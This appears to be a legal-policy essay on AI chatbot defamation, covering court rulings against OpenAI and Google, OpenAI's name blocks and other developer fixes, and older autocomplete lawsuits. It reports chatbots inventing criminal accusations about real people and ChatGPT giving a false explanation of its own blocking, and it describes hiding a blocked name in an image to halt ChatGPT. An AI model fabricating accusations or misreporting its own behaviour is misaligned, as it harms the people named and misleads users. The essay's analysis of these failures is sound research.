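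False praise can also occasionally lead to liability. Henderson and colleagues describe a California case, *Randi W.*, in which school officials had given a falsely positive reference to an administrator who later assaulted a student. The court allowed a claim against the officials, but generally limited such claims to cases of physical injury. A patient who lost only money on poor dental work after a chatbot falsely praised the dentist would therefore have a harder time suing the developer than a dentist whom the chatbot had falsely accused.

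American defamation law generally doesn't let anyone sue over a statement made about a person after their death, so a chatbot could falsely accuse Dr Velling's late predecessor of a crime without much legal risk. A chatbot trained to speak well of everyone could also make a dead tyrant sound harmless.

Errors about impersonal facts, such as whether a mushroom is poisonous, seldom lead to defamation claims because they damage nobody's reputation. Other kinds of liability don't reliably cover these errors. Henderson and colleagues cite a court that refused to hold a publisher liable for an encyclopedia that depicted a deadly mushroom as edible. Courts have sometimes found liability for negligent misstatements of verifiable fact, and have applied strict liability to aeronautical charts. But a developer worried mainly about defamation has little reason to correct its chatbot's errors about chemistry.

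A count of legal claims doesn't include true statements that a chatbot withholds. If a chatbot doesn't tell a patient about a dentist's malpractice verdict, she probably won't know that it could have. The dentist has no reason to complain, and the developer avoids a possible dispute.

**Errors that nobody discovers** don't appear there either. Dr Schmane might notice that she has fewer patients without ever learning why. Even when people discover an error and sue, the amount paid is a poor guide to how false or harmful the statement was. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* reports that most AI defamation cases have ended in dismissal or a quiet settlement, often before any substantive ruling. A court can dismiss a case about a false statement because the claimant can't prove fault, in which case the developer pays no damages. Other developers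 also learn little from private settlements about which precautions would have prevented the claim.

Reducing claims and improving truthfulness go together when the developer has no cheap way to avoid paying for a falsehood. A name block protects only people the developer already knows about. If the developer must also pay for a first false accusation, it has to protect people who have never complained. It could check quotations, or train the chatbot to reply "I have no information about Dr Velling" when that is true, which would give her no reason to sue. Refusing all questions about dentists would also prevent the claim, so the developer would prefer the honest answer only if it earned enough from those questions.

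## What courts have credited and punished

Judges in the United States and Germany have begun to decide whether a developer is liable for false accusations its system produces. Three decisions explain in most detail what the developer did right or wrong, but they carry different weight because the judges ruled at different stages. A Georgia judge ruled in 2025 after both sides had gathered evidence. In 2026, a Munich court granted a preliminary injunction, which is a fast and provisional order. The same year, a Delaware judge ruled on the claimant's allegations alone, which she had to accept as true at that stage.

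### The three disputes

In the Georgia case, a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. According to *AI one year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us* (Tedone, 2026), several attempts failed before ChatGPT produced a summary, which falsely linked the radio host Mark Walters to embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted the company summary judgment, finding the evidence too weak to support a trial.

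The Delaware claimant is Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who had already settled a similar claim against Meta. He sued Google over 22 statements that he says its AI products made about him between August 14 and October 17, 2025. They include accusations of rape, claims that he has a criminal record and a story that he shot a man in the leg. Google does not contend that any of them is true. Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, on July 24, 2026. She did not rule on whether an AI system's output can be defamatory, because Google had assumed, for that motion only, that it can.

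The Munich claimants are a publishing house and its subsidiary. In January 2026, someone searched Google for the publisher's name and the German word for a scam, a query that Google's search box had suggested. Google's AI Overview, the summary shown with search results, answered that yes, the publisher was known for dubious business practices, and described subscription traps and bills for phone calls that never took place. On May 28, 2026, the court ordered Google to stop making these claims. The official German text of the judgment is published as LG München I (2026).

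### Warnings

Cason asked what a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have understood. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, by the law professor Goldman, describes why this test favored OpenAI. Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before, had seen its warnings, and knew that its information stopped before the lawsuit began. Within 90 minutes he knew that the accusation was false. According to the ABA Journal, an expert for OpenAI also testified that ChatGPT's response contained warnings, contradictions and other red flags.

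Some of those signals were uniform hedges that appeared whatever a user asked, while others were specific to this answer. The specific ones are closer to an honest expression of doubt, because they indicate that this answer in particular is unreliable. Cason relied on all of the signals together, along with Riehl's own experience, so her ruling doesn't establish that a standard warning would have been enough. Goldman remarks that if a standard warning were enough, lawsuits of this type would be over.

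A patient asking about Dr Velling would be a harder case for the developer, because she may never have caught the chatbot inventing anything and has no inside knowledge of the dentist's affairs. *Defamation in the AI Era*, a client alert from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, notes that the reasonable-reader standard allows "time for reflection", but a patient with a toothache and a list of five dentists may not take it.

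In Delaware, Google also pointed to warnings, but the argument failed for lack of evidence. Starbuck's complaint mentioned no warning, and Google had not filed one as an exhibit. Adams said she could not tell how prominent the warning was, what it said, or whether people who asked about Starbuck saw it. Google can raise the point again once both sides have exchanged evidence. Readers' disbelief will help Google less than it helped OpenAI, because Delaware law does not require proof that the recipient believed the statement. A developer can prepare for this argument by recording which warning each user saw, which would strengthen its defense but not make its answers more accurate.

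The Munich court rejected Google's argument that informed users know not to trust AI-generated information blindly and can check the links beside it. PPC Land, a trade news site for online marketing, reports the court's reasoning in *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. German press law protects people against false headlines even when the article below corrects them, because many readers look only at the front page. The judges treated an AI Overview the same way, as a complete answer that gives readers no reason to look further. They added that the feature would lose much of its usefulness if users had to check every link.

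That last point creates a problem for any developer that hopes a warning will protect it, because the more seriously users take the warning, the less the product is worth to them. But the overviews in this case were labeled as AI-generated and contained no sign that their content might be unreliable, so the judges did not decide whether a clear statement of doubt next to the accusation would have helped.

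### Work to reduce errors

Walters argued that OpenAI was careless to release a system that it knew would invent things. Cason answered that this would make the company liable for every error however much care it took, which is strict liability, not negligence. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that negligence in defamation depends on what a reasonable publisher with the usual skill would have done in the same position. Walters offered no evidence of that standard or that OpenAI had fallen short of it. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters did not rebut him.

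Here a court did credit general accuracy work, which also protects people who never sue. But the evidence concerned how hard OpenAI had tried compared with its competitors, and the reasoning Goldman quotes sets no limit on the rate of false statements. Goldman points out that OpenAI, as the largest company, more or less sets the industry standard and will probably always meet it, while smaller developers may not. If the whole industry settled on warnings and name blocks, a developer could meet the standard by using them.

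OpenAI would have won even without the accuracy work. Tedone counts three independent grounds for the ruling, and the first was that Riehl could not reasonably have taken the answer as fact. Another was that Walters had suffered no loss, which he conceded under oath. Goldman thinks the claim was so weak that the ruling offers limited insight into when developers might be liable.

A better-prepared claimant could propose a specific precaution, such as Volokh's check that every quotation exists in the training data, and show what it costs and how many false statements it would have stopped. Cason classed Walters as a public figure because his radio show draws 1.2 million people in each 15-minute segment, so Walters had to prove actual malice. Cason found that OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors and its warnings ruled that out. Dr Velling would need to prove only negligence, but she would have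 to hire an expert to answer OpenAI's expert.

In the Munich case, Google had to prove that damaging factual claims were true. It produced customer reviews complaining of poor service, but these did not show that a publisher had tricked people into subscriptions. The overviews associated the publishers with disreputable firms, but none of the linked pages made that connection. The source listed first, a law firm's article, never mentioned the publishers. The judges said that Google could have compared the overview with its sources without contacting anybody.

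Of all the conduct discussed in these three decisions, that comparison would do the most for accuracy in general. Google could run it before showing any overview, so it would protect companies that have never complained. It would not catch a false claim that a source makes. It also might not become a general duty, because the judges left open whether Google's duty to check begins only after a complaint. If it does, Google could satisfy the law by checking only the overviews about companies that complain.

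The court classed the statement that the publisher was known for dubious practices as an opinion, but this did not help Google. Although German law protects even unreasonable opinions, this one lost that protection because it rested mainly on an invented connection with other firms. The judges also gave it less weight because an algorithm had produced it and no person held it as a conviction.

The Munich court's reasons for calling AI Overviews Google's own statements could push Google back toward plain links. German courts hold a search engine liable for a linked page only after someone reports an obvious violation. The Munich court refused to extend that rule to AI Overviews because Google's system wrote them in its own words and under its own headings, because they made claims that no source contained, and because the victims would otherwise have nobody to sue. The judges added that people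 can use the internet well without AI Overviews. Google could therefore return to the lenient rule by showing only links when a search pairs a company's name with a word like "scam", but users would then also lose accurate summaries of real scams.

### What the developer did after a complaint

This account comes from Starbuck's complaint, and Google may dispute it. Starbuck complained to Google for more than a year and a half. In December 2023 he posted on X that Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, had falsely tied him to a white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. On July 31 and August 12, 2025, he sent written notices to Google's legal department. The first five of the 22 statements date from August 14, two days after the second notice.

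These dates matter because Starbuck accepts, for now, that he is a public figure and must prove actual malice. In the Georgia case, Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the answer to Riehl would probably be false. Adams held that Starbuck might be able to show that the notices identified the false statements and reached the people responsible for Google's AI, who then did nothing. She has not seen the notices and doesn't know which statements they mention.

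Google argued that a notice to its lawyers proves nothing about its engineers. Starbuck must prove actual malice in the individuals responsible for the publication, not in the company as a whole. But Adams would not assume that Google's legal department had no responsibility for what its AI products publish. A developer therefore can't count on protecting itself by keeping complaints away from its engineers.

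Google also argued that Starbuck should have said how it could have fixed the problem. Adams found no rule requiring this so early in a case, so the ruling leaves the choice of fix to the developer. Four of the 22 listed statements repeat the claim that Starbuck took part in the January 6, 2021 riot at the US Capitol, and a filter for known falsehoods could have stopped the repeats. It would have missed the claims about a nanny's abuse accusation, a career in adult films and a shooting, unless the notices had already listed them. Blocking his name would have stopped all 22, which suggests that this fix would be tempting.

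**The chatbot's statements about itself** also helped Starbuck. He says Google's AI told him that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 unique users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google replied that Starbuck could hardly rely on what the system said about itself while calling it unreliable about him. But in Delaware a complaint survives if its claims are conceivable, a lower standard than in federal courts. Adams found it possible that the system tracks its users and had counted correctly, though she did not find that it had.

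The number still mattered because it allowed her to infer that people other than Starbuck had received the 22 statements. If the chatbot has no access to such records, the honest answer would have been that it didn't know how many people it had misinformed. Starbuck would then have had much weaker evidence of publication, consisting of his claim that his children and colleagues received the statements, and two unnamed people who asked him about things Google's AI had told them. General honesty would have helped Google here, on a subject that no defamation claimant would think to complain about, but so would a simple rule that stopped the chatbot from discussing its own usage.

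The Munich record is firmer, since it includes dated letters and screenshots:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 20 and 26 | Two searches return overviews linking the publisher to scams |
| February 2 | The publishers' lawyers send Google a letter and an email; Google replies that it can't process complaints sent to that email address and points to an online form, which the lawyers then use |
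| February 10 | A new search returns a substantially similar overview |
| February 24 | Google asks for more information |
| By the hearing on April 23 | The disputed text no longer appears; new overviews tell users not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm |
| May 28 | The court grants most of the injunction |

Google argued that it had no duty to act in February because the complaint did not reveal an obvious violation. It said it could not know whether the publishers had links to the other firms. The judges replied that Google had access to the overview's sources and could have checked them.

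Google then argued that the matter was over because a machine-learning revision had removed the text. The judges disagreed because the false claims might return, and Google had not signed the binding promise, demanded in the publishers' first letter, to pay a penalty if they did. In German practice such a promise normally removes the need for an injunction, so Google could probably have avoided the order by signing it in February. But a developer that can't test every prompt takes a real risk when it promises that a sentence will never reappear, and the safest way to keep that promise would be to block overviews about the publisher.

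The replacement overview was better than a block because it described the confusion that had caused the error, which is useful to anyone searching for either company. But it was a narrow fix that did nothing for other companies whose names resemble a fraudster's.

### What the Munich order forbids

The judges' reasoning covers AI Overviews in general, but their order is much narrower. It lists eight claims about the publishing house and fewer about its subsidiary, and forbids them as the overviews presented them. For example, Google may not repeat that the publisher lures customers into subscription traps or cannot be reached by phone. For each violation, the court can impose a fine of up to €250,000 or detention of up to six months for members of Google's management.

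A rough calculation with invented figures shows how strongly this encourages silence. Suppose, as before, that a true answer earns Google one cent and that the distrust caused by a false one costs it half a cent. If one repetition in 10,000 led to the maximum fine, the expected fine for each would be €25. Google would then gain from making one of the listed claims only if the claim was more than 99.96% likely to be true. Even if the publisher did stop answering its phone next year, Google would have reason not to say so. The order adds no such cost to false statements about other companies.

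Two of the publishers' requests failed. One concerned a claim that they worked with a debt collection agency. The court considered this claim too mild to require Google to prove it true, and the publishers had not proved it false. The other concerned a claim that appeared in neither overview, though readers might have inferred it.

Google can appeal the ruling. Xpert.Digital quotes what appears to be the company's response, saying it disagrees and plans to appeal. No higher court has yet confirmed the Munich reasoning.

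### Other German rulings and a pending American claim

Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, an article on a University of Oxford law blog, discusses the Munich ruling alongside three others from Germany. In September 2025 the Regional Court in Frankfurt accepted that competition law could make Google liable for a false AI Overview. The same month, the Regional Court in Hamburg applied personality rights to a chatbot's invented statement. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court in Hamm based a similar duty on unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

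Vetrugno sees the four courts as reaching the same conclusion. They agree that a company can be responsible for what its AI system generates, but that doesn't mean they agree on which precautions would be enough. PPC Land reports that plastic surgeons in the Frankfurt case had objected to a Google overview about a medical procedure, and that the court found the overview was not false when read in full. Google won because the answer was accurate enough, not because of a warning or later removal.

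The Minnesota solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google in March 2025. According to PPC Land, the company alleges that Google's AI invented an attorney general's lawsuit against Wolf River. If the courts treat Wolf River as a private claimant, its case could test whether a developer was negligent in omitting a particular precaution, which Walters did not test.

| Case | Outcome or stage | Conduct that helped or hurt the developer |
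|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI (Georgia) | Summary judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 | Warnings helped, together with a reader who knew better. General accuracy work helped, on expert evidence that Walters did not contest. Removal was not an issue. |
| Starbuck v. Google (Delaware) | Dismissal refused, July 2026; no facts proven | The judge left warnings for later. Alleged inaction after notice supports the claim. She did not rule on accuracy work. |
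| Publishers v. Google (Munich) | Preliminary injunction, May 2026; open to appeal | The AI label and links did not help. Late removal without a binding promise did not help. Failure to check the overview against its sources hurt. |
| Surgeons v. Google (Frankfurt) | Claim dismissed, September 2025 | The overview was not false when read in full. |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google (Minnesota company) | Filed March 2025; allegations only | No ruling on conduct. |

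## What developers did after complaints

Judges have mostly left developers to decide how to stop a false statement, and developers rarely explain what they did, but users could see one of OpenAI's fixes. In late November 2024, they noticed that ChatGPT gave an error message and ended the chat whenever a conversation included the name "David Mayer". Within days, users on Reddit and social media had found five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

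### Six names that ended the chat

Hood's complaint is the best documented. Fortune (2023) reported that members of the public had told the Australian mayor that ChatGPT was naming him as a guilty party in a scandal he had helped expose at Note Printing Australia, a company linked to the country's central bank. He had not been charged. He threatened to sue and gave OpenAI 28 days to act. According to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024), OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false statements, but two South African lawyers writing in Business Day say the dispute ended in early 2024, after corrections to ChatGPT's answers.

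About a month after Hood's threat, a Techdirt reader pointed out that ChatGPT stopped working when Hood's name came up. Filtering out only the false claim that he had been convicted would have let ChatGPT explain that he exposed the bribery, but the block on his name removed both the claim and that fact.

Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, complained in public but did not sue. *Defamed by ChatGPT* (Turley, 2023) describes ChatGPT's false claim that he had been accused of sexual harassment on a trip that never took place, while teaching at a university where he has never worked. ChatGPT cited a Washington Post article that does not exist. When the Post investigated, Microsoft's Bing, which ran on an OpenAI model, repeated the claim. OpenAI's spokesperson responded with a general statement, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Washington Post on ChatGPT Making Up Defamatory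 Accusations*, that called factual accuracy "a significant focus" and said the company was making progress.

Turley assumed that OpenAI would correct the error. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT* (2024), he says the company never contacted him, and that for more than a year people who looked him up on ChatGPT got an error message.

Complaints explain the other four blocks less well.

| Name | Known complaint | Latest known state of the block |
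|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood, Australian mayor | Threatened to sue in 2023 | In force in December 2024 |
| Jonathan Turley, law professor | Wrote about the false claim in April 2023; no lawsuit | In force in April 2025 |
| Guido Scorza, Italian data-protection expert | Posted in 2023 about using European law to make OpenAI delete his data | In force in December 2024 |
| Jonathan Zittrain, Harvard law professor | None; he says he never asked for a block | In force in December 2024 |
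| David Faber, American television anchor | None known | In force in December 2024 |
| David Mayer, a name that many people share | None known | OpenAI lifted it by early December 2024 |

Ars Technica concluded that OpenAI had probably blocked all the names because of complaints about false answers. Techdirt called this speculation. The Ars Technica reporter replied in the comments that OpenAI reads his articles and had not disputed the explanation, but declining to comment doesn't confirm it. The inference is strong for Hood, because his threat, OpenAI's promise to filter and the block came close together, but neither Zittrain nor Faber is known to have complained.

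Suing OpenAI did not reliably lead to a block either. Ars Technica tried the name of Mark Walters, whose lawsuit was then in progress, and ChatGPT answered normally. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* considered whether the blocked names came instead from The New York Times' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, which cites work by Turley and Zittrain. The names of other writers cited in that lawsuit caused no error.

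OpenAI confirmed very little. It told The Guardian that one of its tools had mistakenly flagged Mayer's name and that it was working on a fix. In The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024), a company spokesman said ChatGPT may withhold information to protect people's privacy, but would not discuss individual cases. If a tool can flag a name by mistake, some people may have ended up on the list without complaining. That could explain why Zittrain and Faber were on it, though OpenAI has not said so.

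### How the block worked

The block was outside the model. 404 Media reported that the chat ended even when a user spelled Mayer's name backwards and asked ChatGPT to read it from right to left. The question didn't contain the name in its normal order, so the software was probably scanning ChatGPT's answers as well as users' questions. Ars Technica found that the names caused no errors in OpenAI's programming interface, which other companies use to build products on its models, or on its test site for developers. A business using that interface could therefore still get answers about Hood, and those answers could include the false conviction unless OpenAI had also corrected the model.

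The rule also let strangers interrupt ChatGPT. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, put "David Mayer" in barely legible type inside an image of a math equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the image. Ars Technica points out that a website owner could use a blocked name to keep ChatGPT from reading a page.

Users could not tell a deliberate block from a technical fault. The message "I'm unable to produce a response" gave no reason, and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2024) quotes Zittrain calling it "as cryptic as Microsoft Windows' blue screen of death". After OpenAI lifted the block on Mayer, The New York Times asked ChatGPT why it had been unable to give the name. ChatGPT replied that it wasn't sure, and that it could normally mention any name unless the matter was harmful or private. The claim about names was false, since "Jonathan Turley" still ended the chat.

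Commenters on Turley's blog also asked ChatGPT for an explanation and posted its answers, which gave plausible reasons such as the risk of defamation or a lack of reliable information. These answers are poor evidence of OpenAI's motives, because the company applies the rule outside the model, which has no obvious access to it. A message such as "OpenAI does not allow ChatGPT to discuss this person" would have been just as easy to show and far more honest, though it would also have prompted users to ask why.

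It is unclear whether the five remaining blocks are still in place. On April 25, 2025, MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, reported that ChatGPT repeatedly refused to say who Turley was but answered at length about Nina Jankowicz, who once led a US government board on disinformation. The group attributed this to political bias, but that explanation is weak because the list also includes Hood and Zittrain. The group's test was simple, though, and produced the same error message that reporters saw in 2024. As of July 2026, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 855* listed only three reports about the blocks, all from the first wave of coverage, so OpenAI could have dropped the list since then without anyone writing about it.

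### Correcting, blocking and searching

According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, OpenAI responded to noyb's 2024 complaint about an incorrect birthday by saying it could block certain prompts but not correct the date. If Techdirt is right, OpenAI treated Scorza much the same way after he asked it to delete his data.

The complaint about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT falsely called a murderer, comes closest to a case that ended in a better product. noyb (2025) filed it with Norway's data-protection authority on March 20, 2025. ChatGPT had stopped repeating the story by then, so the filing can't have caused the change, although earlier complaints and bad publicity may have contributed. In an Agence France-Presse report in Dawn (2025), noyb attributes the change to web search. According to BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*,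 OpenAI says the answer came from an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company has since updated its models.

Web search can also help people who have never complained, but OpenAI had ordinary commercial reasons to add it, since it makes a chatbot more useful for news, prices and opening hours. When Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb* repeated Holmen's question, ChatGPT mentioned people named Arve Holmen who were linked to businesses in Norway and said it was unsure whether they were the same person. An answer like that would help a patient asking about Dr Velling, because it would warn her that the malpractice case might involve a different dentist.

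Neowin took the new answer as proof that OpenAI had adjusted its system, but one good answer is weak evidence. If ChatGPT still produced the murder story in one answer out of ten, five harmless answers in a row would occur 59% of the time. A tester would need 29 harmless answers in a row to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in ten.

It is also unclear what caused the original answer. The Decoder could not reproduce the murder story on ChatGPT or four other chatbots, and says Holmen's earlier prompts might have influenced the answer. noyb says ChatGPT's memory of past chats was off at the time and that the story could be reproduced from other accounts, but it has not shared evidence of this.

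noyb also maintains that the false information remains in the system. Anyone with access to the same version of the model could test this by turning off web search and asking about Holmen many times. If the murder story came back, his protection would depend on ChatGPT running a search and finding a good page each time someone asked about him. If it did not come back, that would suggest that OpenAI's updates had changed what the model itself produces, though not that his complaint was the reason.

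### Meta's text and voice answers, and Google's Gemma

Robby Starbuck's dispute with Meta shows that a fix in one part of a product may not carry over to another. In August 2024 he discovered that Meta's chatbot was generating false claims that he had taken part in the January 6, 2021 riot at the US Capitol and had been arrested and charged with a crime. In his complaint, filed on April 29, 2025, Starbuck says that he did everything he could to alert Meta, and that the company was still publishing false claims nine months after he first asked it to stop. Business Day reports that Meta eventually removed all information about him from its text answers. Meta AI's voice feature then produced new false claims, including that he had pleaded guilty to disorderly conduct and had promoted Holocaust denial.

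This is Starbuck's account, and the case settled before any court could test it. If it is accurate, Meta probably filtered him out of text answers but not spoken ones. Correcting a model that served both features would have been more likely to protect him in both, although the voice feature may have used a different model. ChatGPT's name blocks were also partial, covering the chatbot but not the API.

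Meta and Starbuck settled in August 2025. Joel Kaplan, a senior Meta executive, apologized publicly, and Business Day reports that the two sides agreed to work together to reduce the risk of hallucinations. Starbuck also became an adviser to Meta on AI bias. Removing political bias would not necessarily make the chatbot more accurate, because a model could invent criminal records for conservatives and progressives equally often. As Business Day describes it, the agreement includes no error rate that outsiders could use to check whether Meta kept its promise.

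In late 2025 Google removed its Gemma model from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, after Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, complained that Gemma had produced a false accusation of sexual misconduct against her. But Google publishes Gemma for download, so anyone with a copy could keep using it, and the removal did not correct what those copies produced about Blackburn or anyone else. The removal also ended every harmless use of Gemma on the site. Google probably gave up little income, since its main commercial models are the Gemini series, and withdrawing a product that earned more would have been much harder.

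Neither dispute's known remedy gave users more accurate information about the person who complained. Google did better in the Munich case, where its replacement overview included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm.

### What the public cases leave out

The people in these cases are not typical of the people chatbots defame. They include a senator, a mayor, a television anchor, two well-known law professors and an activist with a large following. Holmen was less prominent, but a campaigning organization supported him. OpenAI accepts removal requests through its website, so it may have handled many complaints from private people that the press never reported. It might have corrected those errors, blocked the names or rejected the requests.

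Users found the blocked names by guessing famous ones. If OpenAI had also blocked 1,000 private people, out of ten million names that users might plausibly type, testers who tried 1,000 of those names at random would have had only about a 10% chance of finding a blocked one. The six known names are therefore very weak evidence of how long the list was.

A name block is also much easier to notice than better training. Zittrain's essay about the blocks, reprinted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Possibilities & Perils in the Digital Space* (2025), describes two less visible ways to change a chatbot's behavior. Developers can have experts provoke unsafe answers from a model and then train it on safer ones, hoping the improvement extends to similar questions. They can also give the model standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user types anything. If OpenAI had trained ChatGPT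 to avoid inventing criminal records, users would have seen an ordinary answer instead of an error message, and reporters would have had no story. Press coverage therefore probably exaggerates the share of complaints that lead to blocks.

Published error rates don't settle the question either. The figures that Kalai and colleagues give for OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini come from questions mostly unrelated to accusations against private people. They also can't show whether a complaint led to the improvement, since a company may also reduce errors to make its chatbot more useful.

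Stronger evidence would need a comparison group. A researcher could match each person who had complained to a developer with an equally well-known person who had not, then ask successive versions of the chatbot the same questions about both. If false statements declined only for the people who had complained, the developer was probably fixing names one at a time. A similar decline in both groups would suggest a general improvement, though the researcher would still need to work out how much of it came from legal pressure rather than ordinary commercial development. The test would also have to count refusals, since a chatbot that refused to discuss anyone in either group would make no false statements about them.

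## How search engines changed autocomplete after defamation rulings

The chatbot cases are only a few years old, but search engines faced similar lawsuits more than a decade ago. Google's autocomplete feature suggests ways to finish a query as someone types it, and people sued because it added words such as "fraud" after their names. Karapapa and Borghi (2015), in *Search engine liability for autocomplete suggestions*, counted more than 25 cases about the feature in over ten jurisdictions, some about copyright or trademarks. Google has since published the rules it applies to suggestions, so its response is easier to follow than OpenAI's.

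### How a name comes to be paired with "fraud"

Autocomplete mostly repeats what other people have typed. According to Google's help page, the software looks for common queries that match the first letters, and also uses current trends and the user's language, location and past searches. It can also predict single words and phrases from patterns across the web. The list changes with each letter. In an example from a Google blog post, typing "san f" brings up San Francisco, and adding an "e" replaces it with San Fernando.

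The word "fraud" can therefore appear after a company's name simply because enough people typed the two together. Those people may be victims of fraud, customers checking the company before they buy, people who have heard a rumor, or people thinking of a different company. Counting searches does not separate these groups. Bettina Wulff, the wife of a former German president, sued Google because the suggestions after her name included "escort" and "red light district", as DW reported in *Google don't complete* (2013).

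Showing a suggestion can also make it more popular. A Paris court found that suggestions arouse curiosity and lead users to searches they would not otherwise have made, which Karapapa and Borghi describe as a "snowball effect". Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people a day type a company's name and 20 of them add "fraud" unprompted. If autocomplete then suggests "fraud" and 5% of the other 980 click on it, another 49 people search for it, raising the daily count from 20 to 69 without any new information about the company.

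The suggestion may be an excellent forecast of what people want to search for but false as a statement about the company. Courts disagreed about whether it was a statement at all.

### What the courts required

The German Scientology case that Binns and Edwards cite has the fullest record. The claimants were a company that sells food supplements and cosmetics and its founder, identified in the judgment as R.S. In May 2010, Google's German search box suggested "Scientology" and "fraud" after his full name. He said that he had no connection with either and that no search result showed one.

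On May 4 he asked Google to delete "Scientology". Google replied on May 13 that the suggestions arose automatically and that it could not meet individual requests, according to *Google Obliged to Delete "Autocomplete" Entries* (Raab, 2014). A court had granted a preliminary injunction the day before. Both suggestions disappeared once the order reached Google's representative in Germany on May 27. Google refused to accept the injunction as final, so the dispute went to a full trial.

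The Cologne appeal court sided with Google in 2012. It thought an ordinary user would take the suggestions to mean only that other people had searched for these words or that the words appeared in linked pages, which was true. The Federal Court of Justice overturned that decision on May 14, 2013. In *Google “Autocomplete”* (BGH, 2013), the court reasoned that Google designs suggestions to be useful, so users expect the added word to have something to do with the name. The pairing therefore implied a factual link between R.S. and fraud, which the judges had to assume was false at that stage. They also treated the suggestions as Google's own content because its program had combined the words.

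The judges still did not make Google liable for every false suggestion. Running the software was lawful, and a damaging pair of words appeared only because of what users typed. Checking every suggestion in advance would make the feature unreasonably hard to operate. A preventive filter might be necessary for material such as child pornography, but the judges said it could not anticipate every possible violation of someone's reputation. Google therefore had to check suggestions only after it was notified of a violation, and then had to prevent the same violation in future.

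The Cologne court applied this rule in April 2014. It ordered Google not to suggest "Scientology" again, because Google had refused to remove it. It rejected the claim about "fraud" because Google had removed that suggestion quickly, and it awarded no money because Google was not seriously at fault. Under this rule, Google would have gained little by checking beforehand whether R.S. had defrauded anyone.

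The deletion had to work, however. LHR, a German law firm that represented claimants against Google, describes a later Cologne case in which Google had changed the suggestions for a businessman's name, but the old ones came back when a user typed "b" after the first search word. The court ordered Google to stop that too. LHR is describing its own client's victory, but the failure fits the way suggestions change with each letter typed.

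Five weeks after the German ruling, French judges reached the opposite result and overturned a Paris appeal court's order against Google. Typing "lyonnaise de g" had brought up "lyonnaise de garantie escroc", which calls the company Lyonnaise de garantie a crook. The appeal court had ordered Google to remove the suggestion and pay one euro in damages. The only dispute it found among the linked pages involved a separate company called Omnium. It also reasoned that Google could evidently intervene, since it already excluded pornographic, violent and hateful suggestions. The court thus used Google's existing filters as evidence against it, and a reviewer's correction might count against a chatbot developer in a similar way.

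France's highest civil court quashed the decision on June 19, 2013. The Cour de cassation (2013) held that the suggestions came from an automatic process with random results, so they did not show that Google intended to express the words or to give them any meaning beyond being placed side by side as a search aid. The ruling concerned public insult under an 1881 press law, so it did not settle claims under other laws. But a company in Lyon and a businessman in Germany now had very different chances of getting the same kind of suggestion removed.

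Elsewhere, claimants in Italian courts objected to suggestions such as "under arrest", "sect" and "scam", and others sued in Switzerland over "scam" and in the United States over "bankruptcy". Karapapa and Borghi found that courts reached different outcomes by different reasoning, and that many parties settled before a judgment.

### From single deletions to rules about people

The German ruling required Google to respond to complaints, but not to change its software. LHR says in *Google deletes terms from the autocomplete function* that it reported suggestions about several clients soon after the ruling and that Google deleted them, despite public claims that such a duty would take disproportionate effort. The firm was advertising its services, but the suggestions about R.S. disappeared in 2010, which also indicates that deletion was feasible.

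Google then made complaints easier. Karapapa and Borghi link its form for reporting offensive predictions to *Google Spain*, a 2014 ruling by the European Union's Court of Justice. They expected the ruling to help private people remove suggestions under data-protection law, even without proof of harm. In February 2017, Google was testing a link directly below the search box for reporting suggestions, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Tests Method To Report Autocomplete Suggestions* (2017). Google now has a separate form for legal complaints, and it warns people who use the ordinary form that it "might not remove the prediction".

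Google's filter also went well beyond what the German judges had asked for. Google (2016) explained in June of that year that its software was designed not to complete a person's name with offensive or disparaging terms, and that the same rules applied to everyone. The filter protects Dr Velling even if she never complains or learns what people type about her. Legal pressure on behalf of a few claimants may have led to this general fix, but the evidence for that is weak. Google said only that it had made the change "a while ago", after feedback that autocomplete too often produced hurtful queries about people. That feedback may have included legal complaints, which a company facing lawsuits has little reason to credit.

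Google had also begun filtering before any high court told it to. It had filtered piracy terms since the beginning of 2011, according to IRIS, a legal newsletter of the European Audiovisual Observatory. Karapapa and Borghi say that pressure from the entertainment industry and government officials led search engines to exclude words such as "torrent", which people use to find pirated music and films. In July 2012 the Cour de cassation ruled in a music producers' case that such filtering could help prevent infringement even if it worked only partially.

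Because German and French law differed, a researcher could test how much the rulings mattered by comparing archived suggestions for similar names in the two countries from 2012 to 2016. If disparaging suggestions became rarer in Germany first, the German ruling probably caused part of the change. If they became rarer in both countries at the same time, Google's own explanation would fit better, though Google might also have applied the strictest country's law everywhere because that was simpler.

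Google's current rules go beyond people's reputations, and only some of them depend on evidence:

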